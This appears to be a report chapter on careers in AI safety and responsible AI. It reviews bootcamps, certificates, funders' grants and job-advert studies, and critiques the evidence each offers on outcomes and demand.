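The evaluations week saved participants the least time. Some also wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to choose a baseline and how to tell a real difference from chance. This judgement matters more now that coding agents can do much of the programming. A bootcamp might prepare people better for the available jobs if it spent less time on building tests and more on criticising them.

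Some participants could have learned the material alone but probably wouldn't have. One said that the main benefit of ARENA was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course that teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays. TARA took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and paid back A$165 to those who attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and completed a project. The 19 people who finished put their chance of completing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, according to TARA. If they were right, about eight of them would have finished anyway. People are poor judges of what they would have done, but the estimate seems plausible because people often abandon online courses.

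### Bootcamps for other newcomers

ML4Good (2026) offers free eight-day residential bootcamps to people with less technical experience, and ran four in Europe in summer 2026. Participants choose between a technical track and one on governance and strategy. A typical bootcamp has accepted about 20 of 130 to 150 applicants and cost around €30,000, or €1,500 per person. The bootcamp lets someone try either kind of work before spending months on it, but eight days is too short to train an engineer.

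BlueDot has also tried to address the shortage of operations staff, running a short bootcamp in May 2025 for people who already had operations experience (BlueDot Impact, 2025). Participants learned to discuss the main ideas in AI safety, explain what the key organisations do, and use AI tools in their work. A short course suits such people because an experienced accountant can learn about the field far more quickly than a recent graduate can gain ten years' experience. BlueDot reported that 86% of ratings were five stars, but the number of vacancies participants filled would be a better measure of success.

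### Do bootcamps lead to jobs?

When ARENA's summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of these participants got that chance by being at ARENA or the office it shares with other AI safety organisations. Thirteen more were applying for jobs or planning to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

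ARENA calls these outcomes "an exceptional return" and counts the two hiring processes as "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that people would not otherwise have got, although neither person had a job yet. It reported a similar result for the previous course, in January and February 2026, when four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes at the end, one of them as a direct result of the course. The last day of a course is too early to judge its effect on careers, and many of those applying may since have found work.

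Later figures would still need a comparison group. Eight of the 26 arrived from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and ARENA selects people who are likely to pursue such work. None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters reviewed, including BlueDot and ARENA, had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. She suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, because the two groups should be nearly equal in ability.

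A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes objected that this would miss the people who matter most. He thought that the best three participants in a bootcamp often achieve more than all the others combined, and that nobody of that quality is narrowly rejected.

ARENA could also compare its participants with the people it selected who couldn't attend, eight for the summer course and nine for January. They passed the same test and interview as those who attended, and some were presumably among the strongest applicants. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because some may have dropped out to take a better offer and others may attend a later course, but ARENA could look up all 17 in an afternoon.

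Small samples make either method unreliable. Suppose that a year later 13 of 26 participants work in AI safety, compared with 8 of 26 people who narrowly missed out. That gap could easily be due to chance. If the same proportions held over five courses, the totals would be 65 of 130 and 40 of 130, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance. Programmes could reach that sample size sooner by pooling their data. ML4Good responded to the review by publishing its own impact assessment, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

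### What a degree adds

Universities have much more time with students than a bootcamp does. Some add an ethics module to a computing degree, an approach that Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge has supported. The Public Interest Technology University Network links universities that teach public-interest technology. Doctoral centres train PhD students together around a shared subject, such as the safety of AI systems at the University of York's SAINTS centre.

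A module can introduce hundreds of students to fairness testing, including many who would never apply to a specialist programme. It should also teach them when they need a sociologist or a lawyer, to avoid the false confidence that Raji and colleagues criticise.

A doctorate is the formal qualification closest to what AI safety employers want, because students have to choose a question, recover from failed experiments and finish something over several years without constant direction. The subject may matter less than this practice in working independently. In one ARENA cohort, 12 of the 26 participants held or were working towards a doctorate, and the group's fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They still needed training in the tools of AI safety. ARENA thinks this cohort rated its initial skills lower than the previous cohort did because it included many doctoral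 researchers from outside AI safety.

The main drawback of a degree is the time it takes. ARENA warns that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months, so a student who starts a four-year doctorate now may finish with methods that nobody uses. The judgement she develops should stay useful for longer. But someone who already has a doctorate in physics would usually do better to take a bootcamp than a second degree.

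### A certificate in AI governance

Professional certificates are mostly for people who already have a career. The best-known in this field comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members include many of the lawyers and compliance staff who handle data protection in companies. Jacob (2024), in *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*, reported that the exam launched in March 2024, a year after the IAPP began offering training for it.

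IAPP's *Certification* describes the AIGP qualification as suitable for professionals in any industry. Candidates need to understand how AI systems work, how they affect people, and how current and emerging laws apply to them. Training Camp's *What Is AIGP?*, from a company that sells exam preparation, adds that the exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which are scored, and that about 30% of the questions describe a scenario. Candidates have two hours and 45 minutes, including a break, and need no previous qualifications. The syllabus includes the EU's AI Act, the US standards agency NIST's risk management framework, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

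An exam candidate might have to say which rules apply to a retailer that wants to screen job applicants with AI. This knowledge is useful to a policy analyst, and someone who has it should recognize when a project needs legal advice. But the candidate doesn't have to test a model, interview a rejected applicant or persuade a product team to delay a release. An employer hiring a data scientist would learn more from an hour-long exercise with real data.

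It is unclear how many people hold the AIGP certificate. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification* puts the number at about 4,000 but gives no source, and uses the figure to encourage readers to take the exam.

### Does a certificate raise pay?

The IAPP's latest salary survey, run in March and April 2025, drew more than 1,600 responses from over 60 countries. LaLonde's *Privacy Salary Benchmark* still used its results in November 2026. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) gives median salaries of $123,000 for people who worked only in privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only in AI governance and $169,700 for those who did both. People with an IAPP certificate generally earned more than people without one, and those with several earned more still.

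Kanthasamy and Jones say they don't necessarily mean to prove cause and effect, but they consider it reasonable to conclude that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable. That conclusion goes further than the data allow. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, which leaves at most about 370 without one. Most IAPP certificates are in privacy, so the difference in pay is weak evidence about the AIGP in particular. Experienced staff may also be more likely to have an employer who pays for their exams.

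Location alone could produce a large pay gap between people with and without certificates. The IAPP puts base salaries at about $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. If certificates had no effect on pay, but 70% of people with them worked in North America and 30% in Europe, compared with 40% and 60% of people without them, average pay would be about $166,600 with a certificate and $143,200 without, a gap of 16%. It would be fairer to compare people in the same country with similar jobs and experience, and to track their pay from before the exam to a year or two after it.

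The IAPP earns money from its exams and promises on its website that certification will "increase your earning potential". It also claims to offer the only globally trusted credentials in its fields. Companies that sell exam preparation make stronger claims. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing an earlier IAPP survey, says one certificate "can boost your salary by 13%". That figure is a difference between two groups, which doesn't show how much the certificate would raise an individual's salary.

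### Hiring and the people who already have jobs

The IAPP's evidence on hiring has similar problems. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024, and only ten said they would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. But employers who need staff may not have the money to hire them, and only 23.5% said that finding qualified AI professionals was part of the difficulty. The IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so both organisations benefit if companies believe they need to do more.

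ISACA (2026), another professional body that sells certificates, reports a worse outlook for privacy teams. Their median size fell from eight to five in a year, and half of the respondents expected budget cuts. This matters for AI governance because Sentinella and colleagues found that 22% of organisations gave the main responsibility for it to their privacy team and another 22% to legal and compliance. A company that is cutting its privacy budget may well ask an existing lawyer to take on AI. The AIGP probably helps that lawyer more than a graduate looking for a first job, since the lawyer already knows the company and mainly lacks knowledge of AI.

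The IAPP now also defines the jobs that its certificate prepares people for. In September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduced a set of roles and skills for both executives and specialist staff. Common definitions could help applicants in a field where the same job has many titles. But the IAPP also teaches the skills, sets the exam and surveys salaries, so it has little incentive to conclude that people could do these jobs without its certificate. Employers should compare its list with what their own best staff do.

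### From knowledge to practice

A high exam score doesn't show that training has changed someone's work, because many practitioners lack the time to use what they know. To measure the effect of training, a company would have to look at what its teams do.

Suppose a company with 40 product teams picks 20 at random for a course on fairness testing and trains the rest six months later. It gives everyone the same short exam and checks how many teams test their next release for bias. The trained staff average 80% on the exam and the others 55%, but 11 of the trained teams test their release and 10 of the others do. The course has clearly taught people something, but a difference of one team could easily be chance. If the trained teams say they knew what to do but had no time before the deadline, the company should move the deadline before paying for another course.

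## Who pays for the pipelines?

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the training that leads to jobs in AI safety and responsible AI. AI companies and public research funders pay for some of the rest. Donors find it easier to bring people into these fields than to keep them there, because a training place is a one-time expense while a job needs funding every year.

### How a grant becomes a career

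A statistician at an insurance company who wants to audit AI systems for a nonprofit could benefit from several grants. Before she applies for any funding, she may take an evening course on fairness testing that a foundation paid a university to design. A travel grant then gets her to a conference, where she meets a possible mentor. To retrain full-time, she needs something to replace her salary for a few months. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, offers *Career Development and Transition Funding* for this. The programme is open to people at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, so she would have to show that her audits bear on them. Finally, she wins a fellowship, whose organisers pay her a stipend from their own grant.

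A nonprofit can offer a researcher a permanent post only if it expects to have money for salaries year after year. That usually means core funding, which an organisation can spend on its general work instead of a single project. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a large example. The research nonprofit gained those commitments in 2025 and planned to expand its research and field-building. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $30 million would employ 40 people for three years.

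Training people costs much less than employing them. A technical place at MATS costs up to about $60,000 in stipend and compute, so $3 million would pay for 50 places. If a nonprofit post costs $200,000 a year, employing all 50 people would cost $10 million a year. Many will work elsewhere, but even if 35 of them join companies, enter government or return to their old careers, the other 15 will need $3 million a year in total. If a foundation trains 50 more people each year with the same results, it will have added $15 million to the field's annual wage bill after five years, assuming nobody leaves.

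Once a training grant runs out, somebody else has to pay. In March 2018 the Ford Foundation approved $1.5 million for the Open Web Fellows, Mozilla's scheme for lending technologists to civil society organisations. The Ford Foundation's *Mozilla Foundation*, an entry in its grants database, gives the purpose as building a "professional pipeline" of public-interest technologists. The grant ran for 18 months. A host that wanted to keep its technologist after January 2020 had to pay the salary itself, and a small charity competing with software companies would have struggled to do so. The "cliff" that some Mozilla fellows described resulted partly from how funders had timed their grants.

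Short grants have advantages for donors. A fellowship produces a list of graduates within a year, and a disappointed donor can stop funding it without causing redundancies. Some funders also give less weight to what happens after the grant. OpenAI's scoring for its *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant*, which pays outside organisations to work on young people's safety, gives high weight to research methods and the team's capacity, but medium weight to a project's potential to continue after the grant.

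### Ford's early backing for public-interest technology

The Ford Foundation did more than most funders to make public-interest technology a field people could work in. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* describes more than a decade of support for technologists, researchers and advocates who ask who benefits from a new technology.

Much of this money was meant to increase the number of people doing the work. In 2015 Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla formed NetGain, a partnership to get more people to use technical skills in civil society and government. A year later the partners announced $18 million in grants. According to Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech* (2016), they gave only $1.25 million of it together and had awarded the other $17 million individually.

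Ford Foundation's *Technology and Society* (2021) reports that by January 2021 Ford's technology programme had 118 grantees and an annual budget of $14 million. The programme also had a $50 million Catalyst Fund for public-interest technology, to spend between 2020 and 2022. Another $38 million went to 27 grantees through BUILD, Ford's programme of longer and more flexible grants. The average of $1.4 million each is enough for an organisation to hire several people and plan beyond its next grant application.

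The Public Interest Technology University Network grew from 21 members at its launch in 2019 to 48 a few years later, and received $18 million from Ford, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Hewlett and others. Inside Philanthropy's *Funders Set Out to Advance Public Interest Technology* reports that the funders earmarked their support for Network Challenge grants, which members apply for to start new projects. Divided equally, $18 million is $375,000 per university, which a department could use to design a course and teach it for a few years. After that, the course continues only if the university pays the lecturer from its own budget, so a curriculum grant works best where a dean has agreed in advance to fund the position.

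### Humanity AI

Ford is now one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a coalition that began in October 2025 and works only in the United States. The others are Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel. Humanity AI (2026) puts the total pledge at $500 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year from each foundation.

Only part of this money is in a shared fund. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* explains that each foundation makes its own grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, work and security), while Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for the group. The announcement doesn't give the split between the two. It calls the money new investment, but a foundation that already funded work on AI and democracy could count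 some grants it would have made anyway.

In May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million in new pooled grants". Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* divides this into $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for the open call, which had not yet begun, so more than half of the money had no recipient. The $8 million consists of ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for a programme called AI Civics. Some reports mention nine grants of $500,000, probably because Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists only nine, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.

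Little of the $8 million is for training practitioners. Data & Society leads AI Civics with the Digital Public Library of America, and the project will start with discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. The Pulitzer Center's $500,000 comes closest to paying for a pipeline, because it is meant to help journalists report on AI. The center gives each of its nine current AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000, so $500,000 would cover payments to two cohorts of that size, but not the staff who train them.

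Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so there could be as few as ten winners or as many as 133. The call closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI had announced no awards by early December. The people most affected by a technology must lead each project. Research-only projects and those mainly about teaching people to use AI tools are ineligible, but audits and evaluations qualify. The largest grants are partly meant for organisations building a full-time team. A trade union could use $600,000 to employ two people for three years, at $100,000 a year each, to investigate how employers monitor staff. Three years is longer than most fellowships last, but the union would need other funding in the fourth year.

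### MacArthur and McGovern

The MacArthur Foundation began its contribution to Humanity AI with $10 million in what it calls aligned grants. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight recipients, including $2 million each for the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. Grants of this size can pay for several researchers, but all eight recipients are established institutions. The foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a separate programme that supports research, policy work and networks of practitioners who use AI in high-stakes fields. These networks are valuable to people who took on responsible AI duties without any training. However, the programme isn't accepting unsolicited proposals, so a new organisation can't simply apply.

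The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $75.8 million in 149 grants in 2025, an average of about $509,000 each. It says it has given $500 million over the past decade. The foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists the 2025 grants. Many pay for uses of AI, such as forecasting solar power in India, running a farm advice service, or spotting beetle damage in giant sequoias. Others teach the public about AI. A smaller group clearly pays for responsible AI work, including $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union to analyse policy and test for discrimination online. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group, received $250,000 to expand its training in AI governance across Latin America.

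The division isn't always clear. Audere received $750,000 to build tools that evaluate health chatbots, and the people building them are practitioners even though the grant is for a health project. McGovern also employs practitioners directly, on technical teams that advise its grantees on testing models and assessing risks. A charity with access to such a team may not need to hire its own specialist, at least while the grant lasts.

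### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises donors and makes grants on their behalf. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. It expected to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work alone in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient's staff. Coefficient supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to a rough estimate from spring 2026.

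It is unclear how much of this pays for training and careers, because the $1 billion covers all kinds of AI grants. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invites projects that help society prepare for advanced AI, including those that build communities and organisations. *Request for Proposals*, a call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, covered training and mentoring programmes as well as research. Research grants can also pay for training, because professors may spend them on doctoral students. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports that faculty there have won over $800,000 from Coefficient for research on topics such as AI agents that behave in unintended ways.

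Coefficient also pays for work beyond catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10 million to $30 million on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The call covers policy and field-building but not developing new health tools, which makes it closer to responsible AI than some of McGovern's grants. A researcher in Nairobi who studies how clinics use AI could have applied.

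### Too few grantmakers

Even when money is available, grantmakers may not have time to give it away. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker who now works at another foundation, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical grants, says that when the organisation isn't funding something, it is often because nobody has had time to think about it.

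If 60 grantmakers had to distribute $1 billion in a year, each would be responsible for nearly $17 million. Giving that out in transition grants of $50,000 would mean assessing 333 people, or more than six a week. One grant of $17 million to a large research organisation would take far less time, even with a thorough investigation. The shortage of grantmakers therefore favours organisations that can absorb millions of dollars and makes it harder for individuals and new groups to get small sums.

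Smaller funders fill some of the gap. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund, a platform where chosen people make their own funding decisions in public, sometimes within days. Another fund, started in 2017 as a Centre for Effective Altruism project, gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, but it is reorganising and may pay late. A three-month wait for a decision is hard for applicants who have already resigned from their jobs.

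Hiring more grantmakers is the obvious remedy, but people disagree about who should do the job. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people to gain expertise in a field first. Critics of the existing funders complain that those who make grants for AI policy have seldom done advocacy. But Hazell joined Coefficient soon after graduate school, and Mendel thinks junior staff can contribute because the strategy for technical grants still needs so much work. One governance grantmaker argues that experience of advocacy is less useful than it seems, because advocates learn little about which of their actions worked. That argument goes too far, because experienced advocates often know when a plan has no chance, even if they don't know which meeting changed a law.

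Foundations also hire from the same small group of experts as other employers. A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker stops supervising junior researchers, and employers say they already lack supervisors. Even so, Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled.

### Money from companies and governments

AI companies pay for training mostly through their own fellowships. At the mid-2026 rate of roughly $125,000 per fellow, 200 places at Anthropic would cost $25 million. One advantage a company has over a foundation is that it can hire the people it trains. But it can close the programme when its priorities change, and a fellow it doesn't hire is in the same position as any other graduate.

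The OpenAI Foundation attaches fewer conditions to its grants to outside organisations. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can choose any company's tools or none. Most of the money will go to community services, arts groups and local news, so it doesn't count as spending on practitioners. Still, a local newspaper could use its grant to pay a reporter who investigates algorithms.

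Public money mostly reaches people outside government through universities. UK Research and Innovation, the British research funder, supports both the BRAID fellowships and doctoral training such as York's in AI safety. A doctorate provides income for several years, rather than the three months of a short fellowship, and doesn't depend on a donor's wealth. But it leads to a permanent academic post only if a university has one available. Public funding is also of little use to a campaign group that needs to hire a technologist quickly.

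### Comparing the two streams

The largest published sums cover very different things.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes |
| Coefficient, from Good Ventures | About $1 billion, expected | 2026 | AI grants of every kind |
| Humanity AI | $500 million, pledged | Five years | Ten foundations' AI grants, separate and pooled |
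| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $75.8 million | 2025 | AI tools, public education and governance |
| Ford Foundation Catalyst Fund | $50 million | 2020–2022 | Public-interest technology |

The totals for Humanity AI and Coefficient don't establish that AI safety gets ten times as much money as responsible AI, or show what either community spends on training or salaries. Humanity AI's $100 million a year, which is its pledge divided by five, leaves out McGovern and many other funders, and includes work on art and education that employs few practitioners. Coefficient's figure includes grants that have nothing to do with careers.

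Weekly stipends are easier to compare, and those at Mozilla and MATS are close, though AI safety programmes offer far more places.

The gap between training and jobs may also have different causes in the two communities. According to a spring 2026 forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year. Employing 2,000 of them at $200,000 each would cost $400 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI. Donors could therefore pay for many more posts for a year or two if organisations had enough managers to run them and grantmakers had time to assess them. In public-interest work, a typical $500,000 grant pays for two or three people for a year, and money is the more likely obstacle. A foundation that wants to help a small human rights group keep its technologist should probably pay her salary for longer.

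### Depending on a few donors

A field that relies on one donor is vulnerable if that donor has less money or changes its mind. If Coefficient supplies 60% of philanthropic money for AI safety and halves its spending, the other funders together would have to give 75% more to make up the loss. AI safety organisations saw this risk in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable Future Fund, which had promised money to some of them, closed.

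A dominant donor also influences what people learn. Coefficient avoids whole categories of projects because of how they might affect its position, so those projects may struggle to find money elsewhere. A student who sees that most fellowships and jobs are in one line of research has good reason to choose it without being told to, even if she thinks another matters more.

Coefficient responds that it is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, and its new name is meant to reflect this change. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give. This reduces the risk that one family's decision could leave the field without funding, but it does less to make funders' judgements independent. Donors who follow the same adviser may all turn down the same applicant. Coefficient's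 staff point out that they have private information about grantees that other funders lack, which makes their advice useful but also hard to challenge.

The responsible AI community has a milder version of this problem. Three organisations receive money from both Humanity AI's first grants and MacArthur's aligned grants: AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society. Together with Data & Society's library partner, they receive $7.5 million of the $18 million in those two rounds. All three have strong records, but foundations that consult each other can easily keep choosing the same organisations.

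Another worry is that donors from the AI industry may profit from the technology their grantees criticise. The Pulitzer Center accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that Humanity AI's founders want to reduce developers' influence over how AI evolves. AI safety may come to depend more on wealth from the AI industry. In spring 2026 a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027, which would make it easier for staff and early investors to give money away. If AI shares fell, donors whose fortunes are in them would also all have less to give at the same time.

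Defenders of this funding can point out that refusing it would leave useful work undone, and that some of it comes with few conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's unrestricted grants, for example, give a nonprofit more freedom than many project grants from a traditional foundation. But a recipient that hopes for a second grant may avoid offending the donor. A list of grantees that publicly criticised a company and then had their funding renewed by its shareholders would be better evidence of independence.

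A nonprofit that gets 80% of its income from a single donor could partly protect itself by asking for three years' notice of any cut, or for permission to put part of each grant into a reserve. A reserve covering a year's salaries would let its researchers publish an unwelcome finding and still have time to look for other money.

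## Has employer demand grown?

Employers mention ethics, governance and safety in far more adverts for AI jobs than they did in 2018. It is much less certain how many of those adverts are for practitioners. Estimates range from under 1% to about 10% of AI adverts, depending on which words researchers search for. Some large technology companies also closed their ethics and safety teams while the share was rising.

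### Four million job adverts

Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest study of these adverts, *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*. They used data from Lightcast, which collects job adverts from more than 65,000 websites and removes duplicates. Using 72 keywords for AI skills, they found 4,457,851 American adverts for AI jobs from 2018 to 2023.

They then searched those adverts for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. They built the lists by asking the language model GPT-4 for suggestions, adding terms from earlier studies, and revising the lists over several rounds with expert review. The ethics terms included fairness, transparency and privacy, and the governance terms included compliance, risk management and oversight. They found 388,107 adverts with ethics skills and 367,439 with governance skills. Since 114,913 adverts had both, the total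 is 640,633, or about 107,000 a year.

Wiese and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as demand for more than 100,000 professionals a year with expertise in AI ethics and governance. An insurer's advert for a data scientist who knows privacy law counts as much as a company's advert for a head of AI ethics, even though the data scientist may spend only an hour a month on privacy. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate specialists from people for whom ethics is a small part of the job. Their contract with Lightcast also stops them from publishing the full keyword lists, so nobody else can check how many adverts the count would lose without a common keyword like "compliance".

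The trend is more informative than the total because the keywords didn't change. About 6% of AI adverts asked for these skills in 2018 and about 10% in 2023. These percentages seem to apply to ethics and governance separately, since each averaged between 8% and 9% over the six years and the two together made up 14%. Governance skills were more common at first, but ethics skills moved slightly ahead in 2021.

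### The fall in 2023

The share of AI adverts asking for ethics skills can rise while the number of such adverts falls. The total number of AI adverts nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then dropped almost to its 2018 level in 2023, a year of heavy layoffs in the technology industry. Suppose employers posted 100 AI adverts in 2018, 200 in 2022 and 100 in 2023. At shares of 6% in 2018 and 10% in 2023, the number asking for ethics skills would have risen from six to ten. But if the share in 2022 was 9%, the number would have fallen from 18 that year to ten in 2023.

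Wiese and colleagues say that ethics and governance adverts fell less than AI adverts in general. This is encouraging, because a company that regarded these skills as a luxury might have dropped them first. But a change in the mix of jobs advertised could also explain the difference. If technology companies stopped hiring engineers while banks kept hiring risk specialists, the ethics and governance share of AI adverts would rise without any employer becoming more interested in ethics.

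AI hiring has since recovered. The share of American job adverts that mention AI fell after early 2022, began rising in mid-2023, and reached a high of 4.2% at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Wiese and colleagues' data end just as the recovery was starting, so it is unclear from them whether hiring for ethics and governance kept pace.

### Banks ahead of technology companies

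The finance and insurance industry had the highest share of adverts asking for AI ethics or governance skills, followed by the information sector (which includes software and media companies), manufacturing, and professional, scientific and technical services. In these industries, the share of all adverts, including those unrelated to AI, that asked for these skills roughly doubled in five years, from about 0.25% to 0.5%. Growth stalled in 2023.

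Finance probably leads because banks already employ many people to check models and comply with regulations. A bank that starts using AI to approve loans can add AI to the duties of its risk team. In 2023, adverts for financial specialists were the most likely to list AI governance skills, followed by those for financial risk specialists, computing managers, statisticians and data scientists. Ethics skills were most common in adverts for computer research scientists, where nearly 5% listed them, compared with just over 2% for financial specialists.

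These results suggest that people looking for responsible AI work can find it at banks and insurers as well as technology companies, and that the job titles are more likely to include "risk" than "ethics".

### Which skills stand out

To find out which skills distinguish these jobs, Wiese and colleagues used the location quotient. Economists usually use it to see whether an industry is concentrated in a region. Here it compares how often a skill appears in one group of adverts with how often it appears in all adverts:

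location quotient = share of AI ethics adverts that ask for the skill ÷ share of all adverts that ask for it

If 4% of AI ethics adverts ask for a skill and 1% of all adverts do, the quotient is 4 ÷ 1, or 4. A quotient above 1 means the skill is more common in AI ethics adverts than in the job market as a whole. Wiese and colleagues calculated the quotient for groups of related skills, separately for AI ethics and governance adverts. For the wider job market, they used about 39 million adverts from 2023.

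Skills in technology, research, strategy, management, policy and regulation stood out in the ethics adverts. Governance adverts put less weight on science and technical research, and more on project management, communication, leadership, operations and legal knowledge. This difference fits the split between researchers and managers in the seven occupations Rismani and Moon identified.

One weakness of the quotient here is that it measures how distinctive a skill is, not how many employers want it. A skill that appears in only 0.2% of ethics adverts has a quotient of 20 if it appears in 0.01% of all adverts. A student choosing what to learn would often do better with a skill that has a quotient of 2 and appears in half the ethics adverts.

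The comparison with all jobs also makes technical skills look more distinctive than they are. Suppose 30% of AI ethics adverts ask for the programming language Python, compared with 3% of all adverts and 40% of AI adverts. Ethics adverts would then ask for Python 10 times as often as all adverts, because most jobs are in places like shops, hospitals and warehouses, but only three-quarters as often as AI adverts. Comparing ethics adverts with other AI adverts would have shown, more usefully, what an AI worker needs to learn to move into ethics.

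Some of the results are also circular. Lightcast's skill group for regulation and legal compliance includes data ethics and knowledge of privacy laws. Wiese and colleagues selected adverts partly because they contained terms like these, so the group was bound to stand out. The findings on project management and communication are more informative because they depend less on the search terms.

### Why other counts are ten times lower

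*Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023) also used Lightcast's data on American adverts, but counted only those that mentioned AI together with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". In roughly the first half of 2023, these made up 0.47% of AI adverts, about four times the share in 2019.

Indeed Hiring Lab searched AI job adverts in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety", and their equivalents in local languages. In June 2025 it reported that the average share of AI adverts containing them had risen from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9%. The share was 1% in the United States, 1.2% in Britain and 1.7% in the Netherlands, the highest of the large markets Indeed compared.

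| What the researchers searched for | Place | Earlier share of AI adverts | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills such as privacy, fairness or compliance | United States | About 6% (2018) | About 10% (2023) |
| "AI" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy" | United States | About 0.12% (2019) | 0.47% (first half of 2023) |
| Phrases such as "responsible AI" or "AI safety" | 22 countries | Near zero (2019) | 0.9% (2025) |

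The choice of search terms explains most of the tenfold gap. Privacy and compliance were ordinary office work long before companies used AI, so a broad search picks up many jobs that have little to do with responsible AI. A narrow search misses responsible AI jobs advertised under other names. For example, Indeed would miss a job testing a bank's loan models for bias if the bank advertised for a "model validation analyst".

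In numbers of adverts, the gap is closer to a hundredfold. Bittle's 0.47% of 113,568 adverts is about 530 in half a year, or perhaps 1,100 in a full year. Wiese and colleagues found about 107,000 a year. Both used the same company's data for the same country, but they also defined an AI job differently. Bittle's figures imply about 230,000 AI adverts a year, while Wiese and colleagues counted an average of 743,000. The number of jobs centred on responsible AI in 2023 was probably much nearer to Bittle's figure, since few employers would advertise for such a specialist without using any of his keywords.

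Even the narrow counts include some jobs unrelated to reducing harm, because a software company can end every advert, including those for sales staff, with a sentence about its commitment to responsible AI. The Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that employers' concern for their reputation may partly explain the increase. But it found similar patterns in job titles, where employers are less likely to put slogans, so slogans probably don't explain all of the growth.

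All three counts rose, although they covered different words, websites and years. That is good evidence that more employers are asking for this work, or at least talking about it. It doesn't establish how fast demand is growing, because when a measure starts near zero, a small number of adverts produces a large percentage increase.

### Does regulation create the demand?

Indeed Hiring Lab found no link between the share of responsible AI job adverts in each country and several measures of AI legislation. The Netherlands and Switzerland had high shares despite limited regulation, and the share in the United States was slightly above the average.

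This finding shouldn't discourage anyone from studying AI law. A comparison of only 22 countries could easily miss a moderate effect. Multinational companies often use the same advert everywhere, so a European law could also change adverts in the United States. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the obligations in the EU's AI Act took effect.

Companies say that regulation influences them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of business leaders by the consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index. In the survey, 60% said the EU's data protection law affected their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act. Companies may meet these obligations by giving existing lawyers more work, which would not show up in job adverts.

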